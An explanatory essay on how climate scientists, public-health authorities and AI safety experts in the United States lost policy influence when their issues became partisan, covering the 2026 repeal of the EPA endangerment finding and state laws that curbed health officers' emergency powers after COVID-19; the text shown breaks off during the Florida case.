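# How climate scientists, public-health authorities and AI safety experts lost policy influence when their issues became partisan

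## What expert influence is and how a party can reverse it

Three groups of experts in the United States gained influence over government policy, and a later administration then undid much of it. Climate scientists gained influence from the 1990s. Public-health authorities had been influential for decades when COVID-19 arrived, and they lost influence in the years that followed. AI safety experts, the researchers and policy specialists concerned with severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, gained some influence in 2023 and lost much of it after the 2024 election.

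Each community lost expert influence, the degree to which its advice shapes what government does. In a partisan reversal, a party undoes that influence because it believes the influence belongs to its opponents. Governments also set expert advice aside for many other reasons, such as cost, so an administration that drops a rule because the rule failed has not carried out a partisan reversal.

### Epistemic communities

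Political scientists call a group of this kind an epistemic community. The standard definition, from Haas's introduction to a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*, is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. Members share values that motivate them, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. For example, climate scientists might care about the people warming will harm, believe that greenhouse gases cause warming, test that belief against peer-reviewed measurements, and want emissions cut.

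An epistemic community and a lobby may want the same law, but Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, distinguishes them by where their goals come from. An epistemic community must derive its policy aims from its expert knowledge, and it loses authority with officials if the aims have another source. A politician can therefore discredit such a community without refuting its science, by persuading colleagues that the experts are partisans.

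In Haas's account, expert influence builds in stages. Officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot estimate, often after a crisis has disrupted old routines. They turn to specialists, who supply an interpretation of causes and likely effects rather than raw data. If some of these specialists then gain power inside government agencies, their influence becomes institutional and can outlast the crisis. Scholars disagree about why officials defer to experts. Organization theorists expect leaders to follow whoever gives credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect them to follow only advice that serves their existing goals and enlarges their coalition. If the political scholars are right, a new president with different goals and a different coalition has no reason to keep deferring, even if the evidence has not changed.

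Cross sorted the findings of earlier case studies into five conditions under which experts tend to persuade. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied these conditions to AI researchers and guessed how long each would hold.

| Condition | AI researchers in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | New, complex and recently prominent | Still complex, though the sense of crisis may fade |
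| The experts have access to decision makers and understand what other actors want | Access to the top of companies and governments; good guesses about national positions in talks on autonomous weapons | Access likely to last |
| The policy field is coherent: respected numbers, technical systems, goals that fit existing institutions | Solid data on bias and error rates in AI systems | Better data, except on the human toll of weapons not yet in use |
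| The experts act at an early or technocratic stage | Open letters and conferences in 2015 shaped the terms of debate | Terms harden and wider political beliefs intrude |
| The experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Fairly united, with high professional status | Unclear, above all on military work |

Besides AI safety experts, Belfield's "AI community" included engineers, academics, campaigners and employees who protested against their companies' military contracts. Belfield expected the community's opportunity for influence to shrink but not disappear as the novelty wore off and the whole area became more politicized. An election threatens some of these conditions more than others. It doesn't change the experts' data or professional standing, but it can end their access in a day and change which goals count as fitting existing institutions.

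Cross's own hypothesis is that a more cohesive expert community should achieve more, because officials take a unified position as the considered view of those best placed to know. The case of AI safety experts suggests that cohesion also has a drawback. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes a small, close-knit community with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on reputation and an outsized influence on policy. Ahmed and colleagues also saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. The closeness that helps experts present a unified position also makes it easy for an opponent to portray them as a faction.

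Cross reviews several criticisms of the theory. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think it takes access to policymakers too much for granted. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts must join political coalitions to get anything done, and so have to bargain like everyone else. Experts who win as part of a coalition are then vulnerable to reversal when the coalition loses.

### Influence, trust in experts and trust in agencies

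Experts' influence on policy, public trust in the experts, and public trust in the agency that employs them are different things, though people often confuse them. Each can fall without the others. Suppose engineers at a hypothetical federal Dam Safety Office have written a rule requiring yearly inspections. If a new president cancels the rule, the engineers lose influence, but the public may trust them and the Office as much as before. If instead the Office discovers that several university engineers faked concrete tests and exposes the fraud, trust in dam engineers falls, but the inspections continue and the public still trusts the Office. If the president keeps the rule but appoints a campaign donor to run the Office, trust in the Office falls, but the rule stays in force and the profession keeps its reputation.

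Surveys of real institutions show similar gaps. In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 67% of Americans trusted career scientists at the federal health agencies for public-health information, 60% to 62% trusted the agencies themselves, and 43% trusted the agencies' leaders.

The difference is much larger among Democrats. Their trust in the recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public-health agency, fell from 92% to 34% in the year to spring 2026, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026). Yet in Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as a year earlier. The two surveys used different questions at somewhat different times, so the gap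 between their figures is imprecise. Still, Democrats' confidence in scientists clearly held up, so they had more likely changed their minds about the CDC under its new leadership than lost faith in science.

### Politicization, polarization and sorting

Politicization is the use of scientific claims, or attacks on them, to gain an advantage in a political dispute. Every scientific finding contains uncertainty, and politicization usually relies on it. Bolsen and Druckman's *Competition over the Politicization of Science* defines politicization as exploiting that uncertainty to promote an agenda.

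Researchers can observe politicization by following what campaigners and politicians say about the evidence, or by counting who appears in the news. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, searched 6,985 American newspaper and network television stories from March to May 2020 for mentions of politicians and of scientists. From mid-March, newspapers mentioned politicians more often than scientists, while television mentioned the two about equally. The count measures prominence, which is a rough proxy for conflict. It would rise even if two governors of opposite parties were in the news for supporting the same doctor, and Hart and colleagues say that politicization, as they define it, need not be bad.

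Polarization is the growth of a gap between the parties' positions on an issue, among politicians, voters or both. Researchers can measure it among voters by asking Democrats and Republicans the same question in successive years and subtracting one party's result from the other's. To measure it in news text, Hart and colleagues took 200-word passages that mentioned only one of the parties, removed the party labels, and used a program to place each passage on a scale based on its wording. They then measured the distance between the average Republican passage and the average Democratic one, which was already large in March 2020 and did not change significantly by May. Climate coverage polarized more slowly. *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020) found that newspaper coverage grew more politicized and more polarized over three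 decades.

Party sorting is the gathering of people with similar views into the same party. Suppose 50 of 100 voters favor a carbon tax, and each party has 50 voters, including 25 supporters of the tax. Ten years later each party still has 50 voters, but 45 of the supporters are Democrats and 5 are Republicans. Total support is the same, and nobody may have changed their mind about the tax, because people can switch parties instead. But the gap in support between the parties has grown from zero to 80 percentage points.

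Analysts have long disagreed about whether to call this polarization. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, argues that Americans have sorted without polarizing. Fiorina uses "polarization" only for a public whose middle empties out, so that the distribution of opinion changes from a bell curve to a U. Fiorina (2024), in *An Era of Unstable Majorities Continues*, found nothing in newer data to change that view. A reply in Government Executive, *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), holds that sorting and polarization are one phenomenon, since voters moved away from the center as they sorted. The gap between the parties matters more for experts than the shape of the curve, because presidents draw their appointees and their support from a party. Sorting is one way that gap can open. To distinguish sorting from a change of opinion, pollsters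 have to survey the same people again and see whether they changed their view or their party.

### Five ways to undo influence

If experts' lasting influence depends on their posts and powers inside government, a party that wants to end that influence will target those first. *Expert knowledge and policymaking* argues that scholars pay too little attention to how experts' positions within a bureaucracy affect what they can achieve. A government has five main tools for ending experts' influence.

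The most visible way a party can reverse expert influence is to revoke a rule. The dam inspections were cancelled this way, and President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. The experts lose a result they had already won, though they may keep their jobs and write the next rule.

A party can rename a body or give it a new mission. A Dam Safety Office, for example, might become the Office of Dam Productivity and keep the same engineers. The federal AI Safety Institute was renamed in 2025 and again in 2026. A new name is weak evidence by itself, because it may signal different work or may protect the old work under a label the new leadership prefers. Finding out which requires looking at what the body produces.

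A party can replace an agency's experts without changing the agency's rules or name. For example, a president could dismiss the chief engineer and appoint a critic of inspections. A critic with credentials is a counter-expert, meaning someone who disputes the mainstream view of a field and whom the field's opponents give a platform or an office. Dismissals at the top are easy to see, such as the firing of the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Changes lower down attract less notice and may matter more, since career staff prepare the advice that directors receive.

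A government can also change the stated goal. If the Office's goal is now to get the most electricity out of each dam, officials may not dispute its engineers' findings about cracks but still give them little weight, because they want to know about output. The Spokesman-Review describes a similar shift in the Trump administration's science policy, away from research on climate change.

Lastly, a party can move the work to another agency. The experts' influence then depends on who does the work there. The dam engineers may move with it, or the task may pass to people with different training, who define the problem differently.

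Administrations combine these methods, some of which do longer-lasting damage than others. A later president can reissue an order in an afternoon, but rebuilding a team whose members have left for other jobs takes years.

### Why the United States

Any government can do these things, but American institutions make them unusually easy. Two parties alternate in power, so experts whom one party has adopted have no third party to turn to. Cross suggests that coalition governments may be more open to expert influence. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Regulations last longer because an agency must normally publish a proposed change, take comments and be ready to defend the change in court. Statutes also last longer because only Congress can repeal them. Presidents choose the heads of most agencies, so a change of party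 brings new leadership to the agencies where experts work. American policy debate also always makes room for opposing experts. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, observes that Americans favor open, adversarial contests between credentialed experts, while many European countries rely more on negotiation behind closed doors, which is more likely to end in agreement about the facts.

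### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for the reversals, and more than one may be true. The first is that industries and allied scientists organized to spread doubt about inconvenient findings and delay regulation, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented in work that The MIT Press Reader's *Why Science Can't Settle Political Disputes* summarizes. The second is that the experts damaged their own credibility by claiming more certainty than they had or by presenting political choices as science. The third is that party leaders and their coalitions decide which experts count, and voters follow party cues, the signals by which politicians show which side their party is on. The fourth is that AI safety is a different case, because the government overruled its experts for economic and strategic reasons before voters had divided over the issue by party.

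## Climate science in US policy from 1988 to 2026

Congress was paying for climate science well before climate became a political issue. It set up a National Climate Program Office in 1978, made it US policy in 1987 to improve understanding of the greenhouse effect, and passed more research laws in 1990 and 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) lists these statutes and notes that none directed an agency to issue rules cutting emissions. Congress has also never passed an economy-wide limit on emissions, so scientists' influence over emissions has depended largely on how each president's appointees used older laws.

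### From a Senate hearing to a treaty

On June 23, 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA climatologist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began, that scientists could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence, and that the effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of extreme weather (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2018). The Associated Press reported at the time that Hansen put the chance of being wrong about the cause at 1% but would not blame that summer's drought on the greenhouse effect. He also told the senators that some details of the warming pattern were only beginning to emerge and needed more data, according to the Pulitzer Center's transcript. Later retellings were less careful. Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*, published twenty years later,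 describes him as certain that pollution was already causing droughts.

Within weeks, several members of Congress responded by sponsoring bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to organize an international effort against warming. Grist counted 32 climate-related bills introduced in Congress by the end of the year.

Also in 1988, two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess the published research for governments. After the panel's first report in 1990, the UN General Assembly took note of the findings and opened negotiations on a climate treaty, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023). Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992, and the Senate consented to it that October without a roll call. The convention aimed to keep greenhouse gases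 below a dangerous level, but Bush's negotiators insisted on leaving out binding national limits. A little over four years after Hansen's testimony, a Republican president and a Democratic Senate had accepted the scientists' account of the problem, but not a limit on emissions.

### Byrd-Hagel, Kyoto and the edited reports

Negotiators planned to add binding limits at Kyoto in December 1997. On July 25 of that year the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that bound rich countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period.

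The Byrd-Hagel resolution was a bipartisan defeat for the policy that many climate scientists favored. Every Democrat who voted supported it, and the senators objected to the cost and fairness of a treaty without disputing that the planet was warming. President Bill Clinton's administration still signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, where it had no chance of approval.

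President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in a letter to four Republican senators in March 2001. He mostly repeated the Senate's objections, but also cited the incomplete state of scientific knowledge about the causes of climate change. He also used the letter to drop a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, arguing that the gas was not a pollutant under the Clean Air Act. The same legal argument reappeared in 2003 and 2026.

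The conflict then moved to the wording of federal reports. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the climate section from a report on the state of the environment after White House officials rewrote it. Two years later The New York Times published drafts edited by Philip Cooney, a former oil-industry lobbyist who was chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality. In one draft, he had inserted the words "significant and fundamental" before "uncertainties". Cooney resigned within days and took a job at ExxonMobil. In a single research plan, the Democratic majority on the House oversight committee later counted at least 294 edits by Cooney and colleagues that exaggerated uncertainty or played down the human role in climate change. Cooney told the committee that the edits followed a 2001 report by the National Research Council, which had described large uncertainties.

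Hansen complained publicly in 2006 that NASA press officers were trying to control what scientists told reporters, and in 2008 the agency's inspector general largely agreed. But under the Bush administration, climate scientists kept their posts and their research continued to appear. Officials mostly fought over how it was summarized.

### Two nominees for emissions limits, and no law

In 2008 each party nominated a presidential candidate who supported mandatory limits on greenhouse gas emissions. John McCain, the Republican, had sponsored a bill to impose them in 2003. He proposed cutting emissions 60% below their 1990 level by 2050, and Barack Obama proposed cutting them 80%. Both wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government caps total emissions, issues permits up to the cap and lets companies buy and sell them.

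The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, the bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Lindsey Graham, the main Republican negotiator, withdrew in April 2010, and several Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were unwilling to support it. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up that July without holding a vote. The parties had become more divided since 2008, but the bill also lacked full support from Democrats, who controlled both Congress and the presidency.

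### How the endangerment finding worked

The Obama administration could also act under the Clean Air Act of 1970. Section 202(a) requires EPA's administrator to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, "in his judgment", contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare (quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). An official decision that a pollutant meets this test is called an endangerment finding.

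It took ten years to get an endangerment finding for greenhouse gases. In 1998 EPA's general counsel advised that the Clean Air Act covered carbon dioxide, and in October 1999, 19 organizations petitioned the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. In August 2003, under President George W. Bush, a new general counsel reached the opposite conclusion, and EPA denied the petition. Massachusetts and 11 other states joined the court challenge to the denial.

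In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Court left EPA to determine whether the gases were dangerous, but held that the agency could refuse to decide only for reasons connected to that question, not because it preferred a different climate policy. EPA staff drafted a finding that the gases were dangerous and emailed it to the White House in December 2007, but officials there declined to open the message, and the decision passed to the next administration.

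Obama's EPA issued the finding in December 2009. It had two parts, and the Act requires both before the agency can regulate:

- The administrator found that six greenhouse gases together endanger health and welfare. The harms to health included deaths from heat, worse ozone pollution, the spread of some diseases and more injuries from extreme weather. The harms to welfare included rising seas, strained water supplies and, in the long run, damage to farming.
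- The administrator also found that new vehicles contribute to the problem. In 2005 the vehicles covered by Section 202(a) produced about 23% of US greenhouse gas emissions and about 4% of the world's.

EPA took most of its evidence from assessments by the IPCC, the National Research Council and the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across federal agencies. Once EPA had made both findings, the Act required it to set standards, so the expert consensus had become the factual basis of a legal duty. In 2010 EPA set its first carbon dioxide targets for carmakers, averaged across each company's fleet, and in 2011 it added trucks. It issued further vehicle rules in 2012, 2016, 2020, 2021 and 2024, all of which depended legally on those findings.

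Among federal climate rules, only those for vehicles depended directly on the 2009 finding, according to the Congressional Research Service. EPA regulated aircraft, power plants, and oil and gas facilities under separate findings and cited the 2009 document as scientific support. News reports often describe the finding as the foundation of nearly all federal climate rules, as Daly (2026) does for the Associated Press in *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*. That description fits the finding's political importance but is too broad legally.

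Opponents tried to overturn the finding in Congress and in court. In June 2010 the Senate rejected a resolution to cancel it by 53 votes to 47, with all 41 Republicans voting for the resolution. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national regulations, upheld the finding in 2012. Later Congresses considered bills to add greenhouse gases to the Clean Air Act or exclude them from it, but passed none. Donald Trump's first administration weakened the vehicle standards in 2020 but left the finding in place. In 2022 Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied mainly on subsidies. A Republican Congress repealed parts of it in 2025.

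### New experts and dismissed ones

On the first day of his second term, January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Unleashing American Energy" that gave EPA 30 days to advise whether the endangerment finding was still lawful. On February 19, EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, recommended reconsidering the finding, and on August 1 the agency published a proposal to rescind it.

In the proposal, EPA made the scientific argument that the causes and effects of climate change were too uncertain to support the finding. It relied on a report from the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, five outside counter-experts, or credentialed critics of the mainstream view, whom the department had engaged to give "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change". They were the atmospheric scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and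 the economist Ross McKitrick. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the economic damage would probably be smaller than most people believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the case for it had since grown stronger.

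The group's secrecy led to a lawsuit. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires panels of outside advisers to meet openly, publish their records and have a balanced membership. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on August 12, 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline of the case, a federal judge in Massachusetts rejected the government's claim that the group was exempt from the Act on September 17, and on January 30, 2026 the court entered judgment that the department had broken the rules on meetings, records and balance. By then the department had disbanded the group and released its records. The court did not rule on whether the five authors' science was right.

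The second Trump administration also stopped work on the National Climate Assessment, the main official summary of climate science, which the Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires every four years. Presidents had resisted it before, and in 2007 a court had to order the Bush administration to produce an overdue edition. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract that supported the assessment's staff and dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers writing the sixth edition. At the end of June it took down the website that held the first five. In August Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government was reviewing the earlier editions and would publish comments on them. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from both the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention.

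### The rescission and EPA's reasons

EPA finalized the rescission on February 12, 2026, and at the same time repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two main reasons.

EPA's central reason is that Congress never gave it the power to regulate greenhouse gases under Section 202(a). According to the law firm Davis Polk, EPA contends that in 1970 people understood air pollution as something that harms those exposed to it locally or regionally. EPA argues that greenhouse gases fall outside the section because they harm people indirectly, by changing the global climate. It also argues that the section requires a direct causal chain from the regulated emissions to the harm. In its view, the 2009 finding broke that chain by attributing the danger to gases from every source in the world but counting only American vehicles as the contributor.

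EPA supports this reading with two recent changes in the law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power-plant rules in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. After *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

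EPA's other reason is its conclusion that vehicle standards "have not and cannot have any material impact" on climate change, because American vehicles produce too small a share of the world's emissions.

The final rule omits the scientific argument from the 2025 proposal. In the abstract, EPA states that it is not finalizing the additional bases for repeal that it had proposed. EPA also states that the rule "does not turn on scientific findings" about whether climate change is real or how far it will go. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal*, which quotes that statement, objects that nobody can call the effect of vehicle emissions trivial without using climate science. This is a good objection to the futility argument, but it doesn't address the argument about authority, because if the Act does not cover global pollution, no evidence about warming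 could matter.

EPA's legal argument is more dangerous to climate scientists' influence than the Climate Working Group's report was. A later administration could have answered the report's scientific claims by commissioning a new assessment. But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program warns that if the courts accept EPA's main rationale, no future administration could regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act.

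The table shows how large a change EPA made. It gives the agency's own estimates for the two 2024 vehicle rules and for the rescission, covering 2027 to 2055.

| EPA decision | Change in emissions (million metric tons of CO2 equivalent) | Estimated net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 rule for cars and medium-duty vehicles | −7,200 | $2 trillion |
| 2024 rule for heavy trucks | −1,025 | $280 billion |
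| 2026 rescission | +8,300 | Between −$180 billion and +$920 billion |

The added emissions equal about four and a half years of emissions from the entire US transportation sector at the 2022 rate. EPA found a net benefit both in making the rules and in repealing them because it changed what it counted. In 2024 it put a dollar value on climate damage and on illness from vehicle soot and smog. In 2026 it left both out, citing uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service considers the estimates difficult to compare for this reason. It also notes that EPA normally publishes a technical document on the evidence behind such a finding but did not include one with the repeal.

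The repeal of the endangerment finding seems to have had partisan as well as legal motives. The legal argument was not new, since EPA had taken a similar position in 2003, and four Supreme Court justices would have upheld its refusal to regulate in 2007. But Trump ordered the review on his first day in office, before EPA had done any new analysis, and Zeldin called the finding the "holy grail of the climate change religion" (E&E News, *EPA repeals endangerment finding*), which treats a scientific finding as a belief held by political opponents. The administration has also been inconsistent about the law. In a Supreme Court case over whether Boulder, Colorado, can sue oil companies for climate damage, the Justice Department argued that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate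 rollback*, suggests that this conflict may have delayed EPA's next step, the repeal of carbon limits for power plants.

### The case in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on February 18, 2026, the day EPA published the repeal. Eighteen young people also sued, and Massachusetts followed in March with about two dozen other states and territories. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 more states asked to join the case on EPA's side. An electric-vehicle trade group challenged the repeal, while the main carmakers' association opposed putting it on hold. Chemnick (2026) reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* that the repeal took effect on April 20.

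The early disputes were about procedure. The challengers petitioned EPA to reopen the question, saying that it had based its futility argument on modeling it had never released for public comment. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that a coalition gave notice in June of a separate lawsuit over the unanswered petitions, which started a 180-day waiting period. That period ends on December 9. In July some of the challengers asked the court to pause the existing case for 30 days while EPA answered the petitions.

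On October 5, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused the pause. It also refused the young people's request to suspend the repeal during the case, because they had not met the strict test for such an order. The judges gave the parties 30 days to propose a schedule for written arguments. The docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) showed no later ruling by late November, so the repeal remains in force and the court has not yet considered whether it is lawful.

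The losing side in the D.C. Circuit will probably appeal to the Supreme Court. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* still serves, while three of the four dissenters do, as *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* points out. The challengers still have that precedent in their favor. The majority also rejected an argument much like the futility argument, holding that a government may attack a large problem in small steps. But that passage concerned whether Massachusetts had the right to sue, and the justices could decide that it does not settle what the Act allows EPA to do.

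### Methods and duration

The second Trump administration used four of the five tools for undoing expert influence. It revoked the endangerment finding and the rules that depended on it. It replaced experts, dismissing the National Climate Assessment's authors and engaging five critics of the mainstream view. For a few months it moved the job of summarizing climate science for EPA to the Energy Department. It also changed the goal of policy to energy production, so emissions carried little weight even where officials accepted the science. The fifth tool, renaming, hardly mattered. The Energy Department renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in December 2025, but that laboratory develops energy technology and does not assess the climate.

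The rescission came nearly 38 years after Hansen's testimony. The petition that led to the endangerment finding took ten years to succeed, and the finding then lasted for sixteen. Trump's appointees removed it in less than thirteen months. They did not need a vote in Congress because the finding was an agency's judgment rather than a statute.

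## Public-health authority during and after COVID-19

Climate scientists supplied evidence for rules that officials wrote, but many public-health officials could give orders themselves. In early 2020, a local health board in Ohio could close every school in its district and ban public gatherings during an epidemic without asking the legislature. Public-health authorities could therefore lose their influence as advisers, and legislators could also take away their powers.

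### Who could order what in early 2020

States hold most of the power to control disease in the United States. *Following the Science?* (Murray and Murray, 2022) explains that federal health powers come mainly from the federal government's authority over interstate and foreign commerce. The CDC could publish guidance and quarantine travelers, but it could not close a restaurant. Health Secretary Alex Azar's declaration of a public health emergency in January 2020 mostly released money and staff and let him relax rules, for example on telemedicine, according to *Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations*. Governors and their health departments could issue stay-at-home orders, and local boards had narrower powers.

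At first, governors of both parties used these powers much as public-health experts advised. Every governor declared an emergency between February 29 and March 16, 2020. Mike DeWine of Ohio, a Republican, issued the first statewide limit on gatherings on March 10, and all 50 states had one by March 26. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on March 19. By April 7, all 24 Democratic governors and 18 of the 26 Republicans had done the same.

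Murray and Murray compared the states day by day from March 1 to April 10 to see what predicted a stay-at-home order. After adjusting for other differences between states, they found that on any given day a Democratic governor was 2.5 percentage points more likely than a Republican to issue one. The pace at which other governors were acting had the largest effect, about eight times that of deaths relative to intensive-care beds. They conclude that science was a low priority for governors compared with politics and the example of other states. That probably goes too far, because experts were urging governors to act before hospitals filled up, and a governor who took their advice would have issued an order while local deaths were still low.

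### The split over closures, masks and vaccines

The agreement on closures lasted only weeks. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, began lifting restrictions in May 2020 and later used an emergency order to stop local governments from imposing stricter ones.

Governors also divided over masks, though only partly along partisan lines. Gyorda, Lekkas and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Mask Mandates and Political Party Affiliation*, counted 39 states that required masks statewide at some point between March 2020 and March 2021. These were 16 of the 25 states that Trump carried in the 2020 election and 23 of the 25 that Joe Biden carried.

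The dispute then moved to schools. During the 2021–22 school year, 19 states required students to wear masks at some point, 27 never did, and five prohibited such requirements for at least part of the year, according to *Predictors of student mask mandate policies in United States school districts*. States with Democratic governors were more likely to require masks, but the share of those states with a requirement fell from 58% in January 2022 to 17% in March.

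Vaccine mandates divided the parties faster. In 2021 the federal government and several states required certain groups to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* describes how quickly the issue polarized. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to make workers get vaccinated or tested weekly, but allowed a mandate for health care workers. The justices decided both cases on how much power Congress had given the agencies, the same kind of question EPA later raised about greenhouse gases.

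### State laws that limited health officers

State legislators began rewriting emergency powers in early 2021. Between January 2021 and May 20, 2022, they introduced 1,531 bills on the subject and enacted 191, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University found that 25 states had enacted laws limiting emergency authority and 12 had enacted laws to strengthen public health. The table uses the count in the center's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023), and some laws fall into more than one row.

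| What the law did | Laws enacted |
|---|---|
| Regulated specific measures, such as mask or vaccination requirements | 163 |
| Reduced emergency authority | 65 |
| Stopped local governments from using specific measures | 30 |
| Expanded emergency authority | 17 |

Other counts differ because researchers used different criteria. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) found that 21 states had limited emergency orders by governors and state agencies. Kaiser Health News, as summarized by Becker's Hospital Review, counted 26 states that had reduced government power to protect public health. At least 16 of them limited health officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation.

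The Nation's Health reported that new state laws required health officers in North Dakota to get elected officials' approval for emergency actions, banned Tennessee's governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination, and let Kansas counties adopt weaker orders than the governor's.

### Ohio's Senate Bill 22

Ohio's law shows how much a legislature could change at once. DeWine vetoed Senate Bill 22 on March 23, 2021, and the Republican legislature overrode him the next day, by 23 votes to 10 in the Senate and 62 to 35 in the House. Democrats in both chambers opposed the override, WOSU (2021) reported. The law took effect that June. Bethel and Hoskins (2021), in *S.B. 22 Final Analysis*, the legislature's official summary, describe four main changes:

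- A governor's state of emergency now ends after 90 days unless both chambers vote to extend it, for up to 60 days at a time. Legislators can end it after 30 days, and the governor then needs their approval to declare a similar emergency within the next 60.
- Legislators can cancel an order by the state health department to prevent the spread of disease at any time. The department cannot reissue it for 60 days without their permission.
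- Local health boards can quarantine or isolate only people who have a diagnosis or have had direct contact with someone who does. They can no longer issue orders covering a whole class of people or ban public gatherings in general.
- People can challenge emergency orders in their home county's courts, and the state pays their legal fees if they win.

If a new respiratory virus reached an Ohio county and three restaurant workers and one elementary-school pupil tested positive, the local health board could isolate the four patients, quarantine their contacts, issue orders to the restaurant and close the pupil's school until it was sanitary. The board couldn't close the school next door or cancel a festival that weekend until someone there tested positive, and even then it could act only against that place. In March 2020 it could have done both immediately. The state health department can still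 act more broadly, but legislators can cancel its order by a majority vote in each chamber.

DeWine objected most to the limit on quarantine, because leaders in a health crisis may have to act before doctors have made a diagnosis. The bill's supporters made a constitutional argument. In the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio General Assembly Overrides Veto of Senate Bill 22* (2021), Republican representative Cindy Abrams argued that no branch of government should have unlimited control over people's livelihoods. A legislator could accept everything epidemiologists said about the virus and still want elected officials to decide how long an emergency should last. That argument is stronger for the 90-day limit than for the rules on local boards, which restrict what boards can do in the first days of an outbreak, when delay does the most harm.

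Ohio's law also doesn't fully fit the idea of a partisan reversal, because Republican legislators were limiting a Republican governor, and many would have had institutional reasons to do so whatever the experts advised. But Democrats voted as a bloc to preserve the governor's health department's powers, so by 2021 the parties did disagree about how much authority health officials should have.

### How the conflict looked inside Florida

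*Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Waldman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 people involved in Florida's response. Thirteen worked for the state health department, two were in emergency management and four were legislators. The rest came from universities, the hospitality industry and disaster-management firms. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, while many of these people still held their jobs.

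Health officials in Florida described being pushed aside. One recalled a meeting in spring 2020 at which the state surgeon general, Scott Rivkees, suggested that people might need masks into 2021. The official said that staff escorted Rivkees out and that he never took part in public meetings again. In 2021 Governor DeSantis replaced him with Joseph Ladapo, who was more skeptical of vaccines. Another official recalled other states admiring Florida's COVID-19 dashboard, which published daily figures until the health department took it down. County health directors wanted to keep it but felt that the state prevented them from doing so.

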